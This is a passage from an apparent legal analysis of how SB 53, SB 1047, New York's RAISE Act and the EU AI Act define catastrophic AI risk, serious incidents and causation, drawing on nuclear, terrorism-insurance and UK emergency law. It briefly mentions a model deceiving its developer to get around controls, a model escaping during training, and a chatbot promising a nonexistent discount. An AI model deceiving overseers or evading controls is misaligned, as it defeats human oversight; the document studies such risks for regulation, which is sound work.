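This list is closed, like California's, but it lists outcomes instead of causes. The power failure in which a model misread a faulty sensor and 90 people died falls outside SB 53. Under the EU definition, it would be enough that the AI system led to a single death. It is less certain that the failure would meet the infrastructure item, because the power came back after ten days and the disruption may not have been irreversible.

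General wording can also be unclear, as European legislators acknowledged when they amended the act in 2026. In the recitals to that amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, they wrote that another Article 3 definition, "safety component", did "not provide the necessary clarity" for companies. The term helps determine which AI systems count as high-risk, and the original definition included any component with a safety function. According to the recital, it should be limited to systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. The definition belongs to a different part of the act from the rules on the most powerful models, but its revision suggests that broad definitions may need amending later.

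### How the Code of Practice finds unnamed risks

The definition of systemic risk doesn't specify what a developer should test for. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice meant to fill that gap. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act.

Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. They must also search for others. The hacking category includes help for human attackers, so it would cover the hospital attack described earlier, which SB 53's list almost certainly leaves out.

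According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the search for other risks begins with five broad types, which concern people's health, their safety, the security of the public, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Major accidents and damage to democratic processes are among the examples. The developer lists the risks of these types that its model might pose. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until every listed risk is acceptable. It does this before releasing a model in the EU and before significant updates.

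In the earlier example, 40 investment funds share a trading model. SB 53 gives the model's developer no particular reason to ask whether all 40 might sell at once. Under the code, the developer should notice that its model could affect a critical sector, find out how many funds rely on it and consider whether they would react to the same news in the same way. If it decides that the risk is acceptable, it has to say so in a report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this report goes to the Commission's AI Office before the model reaches the market.

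SB 1047's open-ended clause would have left a court to decide, perhaps after a disaster, whether an unnamed harm was similar enough to the named ones. The code requires the developer to write down its answer in advance, when a regulator can still object. This also makes the main legal question easier, because a regulator can ask whether the developer searched properly for risks without having to show that, for example, the harm from a market crash is similar to the harm from a nerve agent.

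A developer can follow every step of this method and still learn little. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, describes the tests for systemic risks as still in development, even for the risks listed in the code. For a risk that nobody has studied, there may be no state-of-the-art methods. A company could then produce a few pages of reasonable speculation, and an official would have little basis for rejecting them.

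The code also covers slightly more kinds of incident than the act. According to BCLP, signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Article 3 of the act does not list cybersecurity breaches, which can be dangerous well before anyone is hurt, for example when thieves copy a model's weights.

### Terms that developers cannot test

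*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the incidents that matter. The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention and applied them to ten cases. These included a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, sexualised deepfakes that users made with Grok, and an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Five cases met the criteria for escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The researchers did not test the EU and California definitions on the cases in the same way, so their criticisms of those laws rest mostly on reading the texts with the exercise in mind.

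They mainly object that developers cannot test parts of the EU definition in practice. To use the item on fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would infringe each one and find signs of infringement in its own data. The item on "serious harm to a person's health" depends on a measurable threshold of seriousness, which developers don't have.

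This criticism is stronger for the rights item than for the health item. Courts and doctors routinely decide whether an injury is serious, but a developer has to do so within days, usually without seeing medical records. Deciding whether someone has infringed a right is harder, because even specialist lawyers often disagree until a court has ruled.

Gomez and colleagues fault SB 53 for the opposite reason. Its casualty and damage thresholds are easy to understand but leave out incidents of moderate severity, such as a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. They are right that SB 53 would probably not require developers to report this breach. The criticism would be less fair for thefts of model weights or loss of control over a model, which developers must report if they cause a single death or bodily injury.

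As a middle way, Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which makes banks and other financial firms report major computer failures. By their account, its thresholds are:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- two or more EU member states affected
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

They call these thresholds "measurable, graduated, and calibrated to operational realities". "Graduated" slightly overstates it, because each threshold is a single cut-off, like California's. DORA differs in that it measures several things and sets low thresholds. A payment system that fails for 30 hours and locks out 150,000 customers passes two of them even if nobody loses money. DORA's rules also make firms group incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, an AI agent's thefts from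 400 companies would be harder to treat as 400 small incidents if they all exploited one software flaw.

The comparison with banks has limits. A bank knows how many customers it has and when its systems stopped working. An AI developer may know that its model gave someone instructions for making a pathogen, but usually won't know what the person did next. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", because developers can see the danger but not the harm, while outsiders who see the harm can't see what led to it. DORA also has a different purpose from SB 53. It is meant to catch fairly ordinary failures, and a €100,000 threshold would be too low to define catastrophe. DORA's approach would work better as a lower tier of reporting alongside SB 53's threshold than as a replacement for it.

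The researchers suggest dropping the severity threshold for the most dangerous events. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even one case of smallpox, because waiting for more cases would defeat the purpose of reporting. The researchers' own criteria likewise set no severity threshold for help with CBRN weapons, stolen weights or loss of control. They found only one comparable item in SB 53, which concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This is a good argument for keeping the list of causes separate from the severity threshold, so that a law can require a report when a listed cause is alarming enough, even if there are no casualties.

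Some harms have no clear beginning or end, and neither lists nor thresholds handle them well. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Developers have no single incident to report, and treating the whole situation as one incident would create a permanent alert. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers instead watch for an unusual rise in such cases, much as banks track fraud losses and react when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would have to agree on what to count, and so far OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for overlapping but different problems.

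The researchers' own severity scale also fit some cases poorly. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any single category under its numerical descriptions, although regulators had plainly treated both as severe. Under the framework, the researchers escalated both cases only after grouping many small incidents together. The sample of ten cases is also small, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

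### Three Mile Island and the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"

American nuclear law has used both general phrases and exact numbers to define a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act governs compensation for nuclear accidents, and in 1966 Congress added a special procedure for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". For an event to qualify, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that it caused a "substantial" release of radioactive material or radiation outside the site, and that it has caused, or probably will cause, "substantial damages" to people or property outside the site.

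If the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, victims who sue do not have to prove that the plant's operator was negligent, as they otherwise might, and the operator loses some of its other defences. Victims must still prove their injury, its cause and the amount of their loss.

Congress left the numbers to the regulator, which had to put its criteria in writing. The current version is in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*. A release is substantial if someone outside the site received, or could have received, a dose above a set level, such as 20 rem to the whole body (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). Contamination of 100 square metres of land above set levels also counts. Damages are substantial if any one of these is true:

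- five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of injury from the material
- one person loses $2.5 million, or everyone together loses $5 million
- at least 50 people lose $5,000 each, and the total is at least $1 million

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Radioactive gas escaped, and the governor advised some people living within five miles to leave. Residents asked the NRC to declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The agency appointed a staff panel, held a hearing in Harrisburg and refused in April 1980.

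The NRC (1980) accepted that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", since it had wrecked the reactor and alarmed the country. But the highest dose anyone received outside the site was probably about 0.075 rem, less than 1/250 of the whole-body threshold. The staff had also calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest, and that dose was below the threshold too.

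The exact numbers still left room for argument. The criteria cover people who "could have been" exposed, so lawyers for the residents argued that a hypothetical child who stayed downwind of the plant, at the edge of the site, for about six weeks could have received enough radiation to the thyroid to meet them. The NRC rejected the scenario as unrealistic. It also decided to treat its thresholds as a guide to what "substantial" means, because radiation measurements are uncertain. A realistic estimate in the "tens of rems" would have been enough even if it fell slightly short of a particular figure. SB 53's text doesn't offer the same flexibility, though a developer that has to forecast whether its model could contribute to 45 casualties or 55 would presumably welcome it.

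The damage test was harder to apply. Residents were suing over mental suffering, lost business and lower house prices, and the NRC found these losses extremely difficult to estimate. It was also unsure whether Congress had meant to count losses that radiation did not directly cause. Because the accident had already failed the radiation test, the NRC made no finding on damages.

The NRC would probably have had to find substantial damages eventually. Its *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) reports that victims had received more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs. That is 14 times the $5 million threshold, and the criteria count the cost of appropriate protective measures. The residents received this money even though the NRC refused the label, but those who went to court had to do so under ordinary law.

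The criteria's drafters had not expected this combination. They had set the radiation levels so low that they thought it "extremely unlikely" for an accident to cause substantial damages without exceeding them. They were imagining a sudden, large release, but the actual accident developed slowly, released little radiation and cost a great deal because people reasonably fled. When a definition requires both a particular kind of event and a particular amount of harm, a disaster that unfolds in an unexpected way can meet one requirement and fail the other. SB 53 has the same structure, which is why the $2 billion attack on hospitals meets its severity threshold but not its causation requirement.

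One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought the NRC's criteria reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of radiation. In 1985 the agency proposed three alternatives, including one that would have replaced both tests with a single measure of radiation. It withdrew all three in 2000. The single test conflicted with the statute, which requires two findings, and the others would have lowered the dose threshold from 20 rem to 5, a level at which people don't normally feel ill. The agency also concluded that estimating damages was easier than it had thought.

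By then the NRC had taken 21 years to answer a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which had asked for new criteria in July 1979. The group wrote in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that it had filed the petition to help people harmed by the meltdown. The NRC had the power to revise its criteria but eventually left them unchanged. The delay suggests that letting an agency set numerical thresholds won't necessarily keep them up to date.

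The analogy with AI fails in part because no instrument can measure whether a model's help with a weapon was "expert-level" or whether human oversight was "meaningful", whereas radiation at a plant's fence is measurable and experts largely agree on what the readings mean. Congress had also barred courts from reviewing the NRC's decision, and neither SB 53 nor its copies give any official such final say over what counts as a catastrophic risk.

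### The Boston Marathon and certified terrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer this coverage to businesses and commits the government to sharing very large losses. The government shares losses only from an "act of terrorism" that the Treasury secretary has certified.

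The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) lists the conditions for certifying an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and it must cause damage in the United States (with some exceptions for aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions). The perpetrator must be trying to coerce the public or to influence the government by coercion. The definition doesn't list weapons or methods, so a bomb, a poison and a cyberattack can all qualify. But the secretary cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses.

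On April 15, 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Insurance Claims* (2023). Treasury never certified the attack as an act of terrorism, though most people would call it one. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, attributes this to the size of the insured losses, which state officials put at only $2.1 million in the eligible kinds of insurance.

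| Event | What the law measured | Threshold | Actual figure | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Whole-body radiation dose outside the site | 20 rem | Probably about 0.075 rem | No |
| Three Mile Island | Total damage outside the site | $5 million | Over $70 million paid by 2000 | Probably, but the NRC made no finding |
| Boston Marathon | Eligible insured losses | $5 million | $2.1 million | No |
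| Boston Marathon | Deaths and injuries | None | 3 killed, more than 260 injured | Not part of the test |

The Boston case supports SB 53's separate thresholds for casualties and money. If at least 48 of the injured were seriously hurt, the bombing would have passed SB 53's casualty threshold, even though the insured losses were tiny. An attack that mainly harms people can fall outside a law that measures harm only in dollars. A purely financial measure makes sense for an insurance programme, which exists to share financial losses, but it would be a strange way to define a catastrophe in a safety law.

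Treasury handled the decision badly. It reviewed the bombing internally but never announced that review or its decision not to begin a formal one. GAO found that insurers didn't know whether the attack had gone uncertified because the losses were too small or because of the bombers' motive. Many policies define terrorism as an act that Treasury has certified, so insurers who waited for a decision risked missing state deadlines for paying claims. In Britain, the Treasury has 21 days to decide after the administrator of a similar programme asks for a formal review.

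GAO recommended that the U.S. Treasury say publicly when it is considering whether to certify an event, and Treasury agreed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would write into statute an existing rule requiring Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a certification process. That would not fully solve the problem, because the delay in Boston came before any formal process had started.

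In 2021, 19 years after the act passed, Treasury clarified that the $5 million total includes losses that insurers would have covered if not for policy exclusions and deductibles, because the threshold concerns the size of the event. It is harder to tell which losses count toward SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, and no agency is responsible for settling that in advance. The 2026 House bill would also raise the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029. Inflation has steadily lowered the current threshold's real value, and it will do the same to SB 53's.

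According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, Treasury has not certified any attack, and the government has paid nothing under the programme. The act's main purpose, though, is to keep insurance available, and Treasury reports that coverage remains widely available and affordable. Similarly, SB 53 could affect how developers test their models even if no AI disaster ever reaches its thresholds.

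A broad definition can leave some victims worse off. If Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism, businesses that bought terrorism coverage get paid, but insurers can refuse claims from businesses that declined it. Certifying the Boston bombing might therefore have hurt some of the shops that the bombing damaged. Whether a definition should be broad depends on its legal consequences, including in AI laws. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a broader definition of critical harm would give developers more protection from lawsuits.

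The terrorism law is a poor model for AI because its definition depends on a human motive, which many AI accidents would lack. It also operates after an attack, when officials can add up the claims, while an AI developer has to assess catastrophic risk before any harm occurs.

### Emergencies under British law

The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an "emergency" far more broadly, as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in a place in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, and threats to welfare or the environment count whatever their cause.

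Under the act, a threat to human welfare counts only if it involves or may cause one of eight things: loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of essential supplies, communications, transport or health services. The UK government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* describe this list and the one for the environment as exhaustive. So the British definition is also closed, but it lists kinds of harm, as the EU's definition of serious incidents does, which makes it much harder for harm from a new technology to fall outside it. A serious enough blackout is an emergency whether the cause is a storm, a hacker or a model that misread a sensor. The election disinformation campaign in the earlier example would still not qualify, because damage to democracy is not on the list.

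Ministers can change the definition by order. They can declare that a particular kind of event does or doesn't count, and can add or remove kinds of disruption. SB 53 gives no official a comparable power.

The act also has an unusual test for how serious an emergency must be. Local authorities, emergency services and other public bodies must assess risks and prepare plans only for emergencies likely to seriously obstruct their work, or to call for action they could not take without redeploying or adding resources. The threshold therefore depends on who has to respond. A crash with 40 casualties might meet it in a rural area with one small hospital but not in London. This test is close to what emergency doctors mean by a mass casualty incident, and it has a rationale that SB 53's figure of 50 lacks. It would be much less suitable for an AI developer, which cannot know where a disaster will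 happen or how many ambulances will be nearby.

Bolton Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 short guide* explains that the definition also sets out when the government may be able to use emergency powers. Meeting the definition doesn't oblige ministers to use them. The COVID-19 pandemic was clearly serious enough, but the government relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead. A very broad definition can therefore remain in force but have little effect on what officials do in the largest emergencies.

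Britain can tolerate this breadth partly because the planning duties fall on public bodies. If a council prepares for a flood that does not meet the definition, it has wasted some staff time. A private developer that misjudges a definition may face a penalty of up to $1 million, so it has a much stronger claim to know beforehand what the law covers. California could still adopt the British power to update the definition without making its own definition as broad. The legislature could let a state agency add causes to SB 53's list by regulation, after public notice, and keep the existing severity threshold. Developers would always have a definite list, and legislators would not have to pass a new law for each danger they had failed to predict.

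## When a developer counts as having contributed to the harm

Most of the disasters these laws cover would have several causes. If an attacker makes a weapon with a model's help, the deaths also depend on the supplier who sold him the materials, the scientists whose papers the model drew on and the company that released the model. Each statute therefore needs a causal test for when the developer's contribution counts. Legislators rewrote that test several times between 2024 and 2025 and added exclusions that narrow it.

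### Three legal ideas about causation

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which treats something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works badly when two causes are each sufficient to produce the harm. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each person can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway.

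In such cases, courts can apply the "substantial factor" test, which depends on how large a part the defendant's conduct played. California courts use it in ordinary injury suits, and *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) is a leading decision on harms with many contributors. Charles Rutherford, a shipyard worker, died of lung cancer after breathing asbestos dust from many companies' products, and nobody could show whose fibres had caused the tumour. The California Supreme Court held that his family had to prove only that one company's asbestos was probably a substantial factor in the total dose he inhaled, and so in his risk of cancer. The contribution had to be more than "negligible or theoretical". The jury had put the company's share of the fault at just over 1%, and the court upheld the verdict.

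The substantial-factor test retains but-for causation. California judges usually also instruct juries that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

Another person's act can also break the chain of causation between a defendant and a harm. If a man buys a kitchen knife and kills someone with it a year later, the sale is a but-for cause of the death, but nobody would blame the shop. A foreseeable act usually doesn't break the chain. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because reckless driving by young listeners was the danger that the contest created. Deliberate crimes break the chain more easily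 than careless acts, and most people who misuse a model to make weapons would do so deliberately.

### From "enabled" to "materially contribute"

| Text | Causal words | Whose part counts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 | Someone could use the model "to enable" a harm that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model | The model's |
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | "Caused or enabled" | The model's |
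| SB 1047, final text | "Caused or materially enabled" | The model's, and also the developer's creation, storage, use or release of it |
| Original RAISE Act | "Caused or materially enabled" | The developer's use, storage or release of the model |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | "Materially contribute" | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model |

"Enabled" alone is a very broad word, since even a word processor enables a blackmailer to write letters. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "materially" was added in August 2024 to exclude help that makes no real difference. He gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a highly dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access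 to the original did not help him, ordinary tort law would not treat the original developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. Calvin wrote that the bill was not intended to override that standard.

His example is essentially a but-for test, because it depends on what the criminal could have done without the developer's model. A sponsor's explanation is some evidence of what the drafters meant, but it does not bind a court.

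Under the final text of SB 1047, a harm also counted only if the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it. "Storage" matters when a model's weights are stolen, because a developer that had left them on a badly protected server could not escape the definition just by pointing out that it never released the model. SB 53 covers storage too, and adds "development," which includes a model that escapes during training. The original RAISE Act did not list development or creation, so to cover that case New York would have had to call the training of a model a "use" of it.

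The July 2025 draft of SB 53 already used "materially contribute", according to *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis of that draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The phrase is probably looser than "materially enable". Suppose an experienced chemist could have made a nerve agent in six months, and a model cuts this to four. The model has contributed to the attack, but it is hard to say that it enabled an attack that was already possible. Whether the contribution was material might depend on whether the police would have found the chemist in the extra two months. SB 53 does not define "materially" or "contribute".

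### How courts have read similar words

In 2010 Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. He had taken several other drugs, and medical experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for dealers if death "results from" the drug they sold, and a jury convicted Burrage under that provision. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the case. Justice Scalia wrote in *Burrage v. United States* (2014) that the ordinary meaning of "results from" is but-for causation. SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States* summarises the holding as applying at least when the drug was not enough to kill the victim by itself, which leaves open cases like the two fires.

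The decision helps the state in a dispute over SB 53. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, Scalia wrote that the death had to result from the drug, "not from a combination of factors to which drug use merely contributed". He added that Congress could have written "contributes to" but had not. California's legislators did write "contribute", so a state lawyer could argue that they chose a weaker causal link than Congress did.

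A developer would answer that Scalia also warned against a pure contribution test, because it would count every small addition to a harm. On this argument, "materially" must set a minimum, and the natural minimum is that the contribution changed the outcome. The argument is reasonable, but it gives "contribute" nearly the same meaning as "cause". Scalia was also interpreting a criminal law with a 20-year sentence, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor, whereas violations of SB 53 carry civil penalties.

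Three months after *Burrage*, the Supreme Court read a causal phrase much more loosely. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known in court as Amy. She sought nearly $3.4 million from him for therapy and lost income. A federal law entitled her to compensation for losses that were the "proximate result" of his crime. But thousands of other people had the same images, so her losses would have been almost identical if Paroline had never seen them.

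Under a strict but-for test, she would have received nothing from him or from anyone else in the same position. By five votes to four, the Court refused to apply the test that strictly, because Congress had clearly meant such victims to receive compensation. It held that he owed an amount that reflected his relative role in causing her losses, rather than all of them.

The same difficulty could arise if an attacker consults models from five companies, each of which supplies part of a plan that any of the others could have supplied. Each company can argue that the attack would have happened without it. A court following *Paroline* or *Rutherford* would be reluctant to conclude that none of them contributed. But it could not use the compromise in *Paroline*, of owing a small share, because under SB 53 a developer either contributed materially to the deaths or did not. A court that cannot divide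 responsibility may require a larger contribution before it finds that a developer contributed materially.

The choice of test also affects how many victims count. Suppose an attacker would have killed 40 people without a model's advice but kills 60 with it. Under a strict but-for test, the advice caused 20 deaths, well below the threshold of more than 50. If contributing to the attack as a whole is enough, the model contributed to all 60. The text refers to contributing "to the death of" the victims, which slightly favours the strict count, because 40 of them would have died anyway. But if the advice improved the whole attack, nobody could identify the 20 who would have lived, and a court would probably count all 60.

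A California court would probably read "materially contribute" much as the court in *Rutherford* read "substantial factor". The developer would have to have played a real and more than trivial part in the deaths, but there would be no need to prove that they would not have happened otherwise.

### New York's rule on human attackers

According to AGORA's text of the original RAISE Act, harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" would count as resulting from the developer's activities only under three conditions. This rule mattered mainly for CBRN weapons, because the act's other route to critical harm already required the model to act with no meaningful human intervention.

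The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. This requirement probably added only a little to "materially enabled". Suppose a model translated one crucial page for an attacker who did all the other work himself over several years. The translation may have enabled the attack if he had no other way to read the page, but a jury could decide that it played too small a part to be substantial.

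The attacker's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities". This phrase combines two standards, foreseeability and probability, that can give opposite answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will try to make a weapon, but it would rarely think a successful attack probable. If "probable" meant more likely than not, almost no misuse would qualify, and the act's weapons provision would have had very little effect.

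New York's ordinary law is less demanding. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, where boiling enamel burned a worker. New York's highest court held that a jury could blame the contractor, which had put up only a flimsy barrier, because a car entering the site was the obvious danger even if nobody could have predicted the seizure. By that reasoning, a developer whose own tests showed that novices could use its model to make a weapon would have foreseen the danger, however unlikely any particular attack was. A court might have read "probable consequence" in light of such cases, but the developer would have objected that legislators added "probable" to set a stricter test.

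**Prevention.** The state also had to show that an alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the attacker's conduct. The phrase "alternative design" comes from product liability law, where an injured person often has to prove that the manufacturer could have made a safer product. For a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, the state could point to measures such as removing dangerous material from the training data or suspending a user who asks suspicious questions. If the developer had published the model's weights for anyone to download, it could no longer monitor users, and the state would have to argue that the developer should have trained the model differently or kept the weights private.

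The act banned deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under this condition, however, misuse that no reasonable measure could prevent or mitigate did not count as critical harm. A developer could therefore have argued that the ban did not apply to a dangerous model if nobody knew how to make it safe. The state's best answer would have been that limiting access to the model is itself a security measure, and that this measure is nearly always available.

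The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the whole rule. The state could argue that legislators who delete a limit normally intend to remove it, so harm from human attackers now counts whenever the developer contributed materially. A developer could reply that legislators did not specifically decide to drop this rule, because they repealed the entire article and adopted California's definition, which had never contained such a rule. The developer could add that New York's ordinary law on intervening acts still applies.

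The developer's account of the history is quite plausible but may not help much. The new definition covers models that give "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which implies that someone else uses that assistance. If every attacker broke the chain of causation, that part of the definition would be almost meaningless. A court would therefore probably hold that an attacker who uses a model's help in the expected way does not break the chain, and that the state no longer has to show that the attack was probable or preventable.

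The 2026 text still lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The original act contained nearly the same clause alongside the deleted rule, so the clause is not a substitute for that rule. It also preserves only the right to make the argument. A developer could have contributed to an attack even if a terrorist was responsible for it, because two parties can both be responsible.

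The word "factor" is broad enough that a developer might try to blame the model itself. California's AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), found no case in which this defence had worked. Air Canada had tried a similar defence after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay the passenger $812.02.

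AB 316 concerns harm to a plaintiff, so it may not apply when the attorney general enforces SB 53. It also leaves other defences available. The committee noted that defendants may still present evidence to rebut a plaintiff's case, so a California developer can argue that a human attacker, rather than its model, was the real cause.

### Information that anyone could have found

Under the early version of SB 1047, a harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to an April 2024 analysis from the California Legislature. This test, which applied to every kind of harm the bill listed, considered what an attacker could have done if no covered models existed.

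In June 2024, a California Assembly committee replaced the test because it thought the wording too generous to developers. In its analysis, the committee wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, since the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". Senator Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore wrote an exclusion for harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible".

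The objection is stronger for crimes that skilled humans already commit than for the robot example, because one person with a knife could hardly cause mass casualties. If a model stole a billion dollars by itself, its developer might have argued that an expert gang could have done the same without much more difficulty. The early test also did not specify whose difficulty mattered. A foreign intelligence service would find few of these attacks much harder without a model, but an untrained person would find nearly all of them harder.

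The committee called its own solution "imperfect". The exclusion gave developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from most liability for what their users post. It also did not address information people find online that another advanced AI system originally produced.

The final text of California's SB 1047 narrowed the exclusion to information that is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Calvin explained that the exclusion would not cover information accessible only to people with highly specialised skills. He said that if a model expertly combined obscure virology papers and someone used the result to release a biological weapon, that would be a critical harm.

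SB 53 has a different test. In the text from AGORA, the exclusion applies if the public can already get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Legislators added this exclusion to address opponents' concerns, according to the September analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

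SB 1047's test concerns the person looking for the information, while SB 53's concerns the form in which it is available, so they give different results when a model copies something obscure. Suppose a model reproduces a passage from a technical report that is free online but that only a specialist would know to look for. SB 1047's exclusion probably would not apply, because an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the passage. SB 53's exclusion applies because the passage is publicly accessible in the same form, even if the attacker would never have found it. If the model instead explains the report in plain language and corrects its mistakes, neither exclusion clearly protects the developer.

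Translation is a harder case. A translated paper has the same content as the original, but the change in form lets someone who cannot read the original understand it. A developer could reply that translation adds nothing dangerous and that dictionaries are public too.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about which sources count. Under SB 1047, a developer could point to a smaller model that gave the same answers, because the bill ruled out only "covered" models, which are very expensive to train. SB 53 rules out foundation models of any size, which also weakens the argument that a rival's chatbot would have helped an attacker just as much. But SB 53 does not fully solve the problem that the Assembly committee identified in 2024. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the website is, under a literal reading, a source other than a foundation model. A court could consider where the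 website got the answer, though that would often be impossible to determine.

The exclusion protects developers only when the danger comes from information. It does not apply if a model breaks into a bank by itself, even if every technique it used appears in a textbook.

The early test fits marginal risk better than either exclusion, because it measures what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. It could cover a model that gives only textbook answers but coaches a novice for months, which may help him far more than the textbook would. The exclusions are more practical, because a developer can often check them by searching for the information, without running an experiment on how much its model helps novices. Legislators could have kept the early test for advice and dropped it for things a model does by itself, which would have dealt with the robot case.

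### Other software and the federal government

Developers rarely control everything that other companies attach to their models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk therefore excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a factory's control program uses a frontier model to translate its error messages. If the program fails and the factory explodes, but the translations were accurate, the definition excludes the harm even though the model was part of the system.

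This exclusion may be unnecessary, because the main definition already requires the developer's activity to contribute materially to the deaths or damage. But it does make clear that the model itself must have played a part. A court looking for a further purpose might conclude that legislators wanted to reassure developers whose models are built into thousands of products.

SB 1047's version differed slightly, excluding a combined harm if the model did not materially contribute to "the other software's ability" to cause or enable it. Suppose a criminal's program locks companies' files, and a frontier model then negotiates the ransoms without supervision. The developer could argue under SB 1047 that its model did nothing to improve the program's ability to lock files. Under SB 53, that would not matter, because the model contributed to the harm if it persuaded victims to pay a billion dollars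 they would otherwise have kept.

SB 53 also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", which most obviously applies to military operations. If an American agency lawfully used an autonomous model to disable an enemy's power grid, the cyberattack could cause billions of dollars in damage, but it would not be a catastrophic risk under the act. The exclusion does not extend to state police, foreign governments or unlawful federal activity. It is less clear whether it covers a private contractor running an operation for an agency.

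The word "lawful" could put a developer in a difficult position, because it may not know what an agency is doing with its model, let alone whether a court would approve. State judges would be reluctant to decide whether a secret military operation was legal, and would probably presume that it was unless another court had already ruled otherwise.

SB 1047's definition had no such exclusion. Instead, the bill suspended a developer's main safety duties to the extent that they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. All other uses of the same model remained covered. This exception was narrower, since most federal contracts would not forbid a company to test its model or write a safety protocol. The original RAISE Act had neither provision.

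### Sixty deaths from published material

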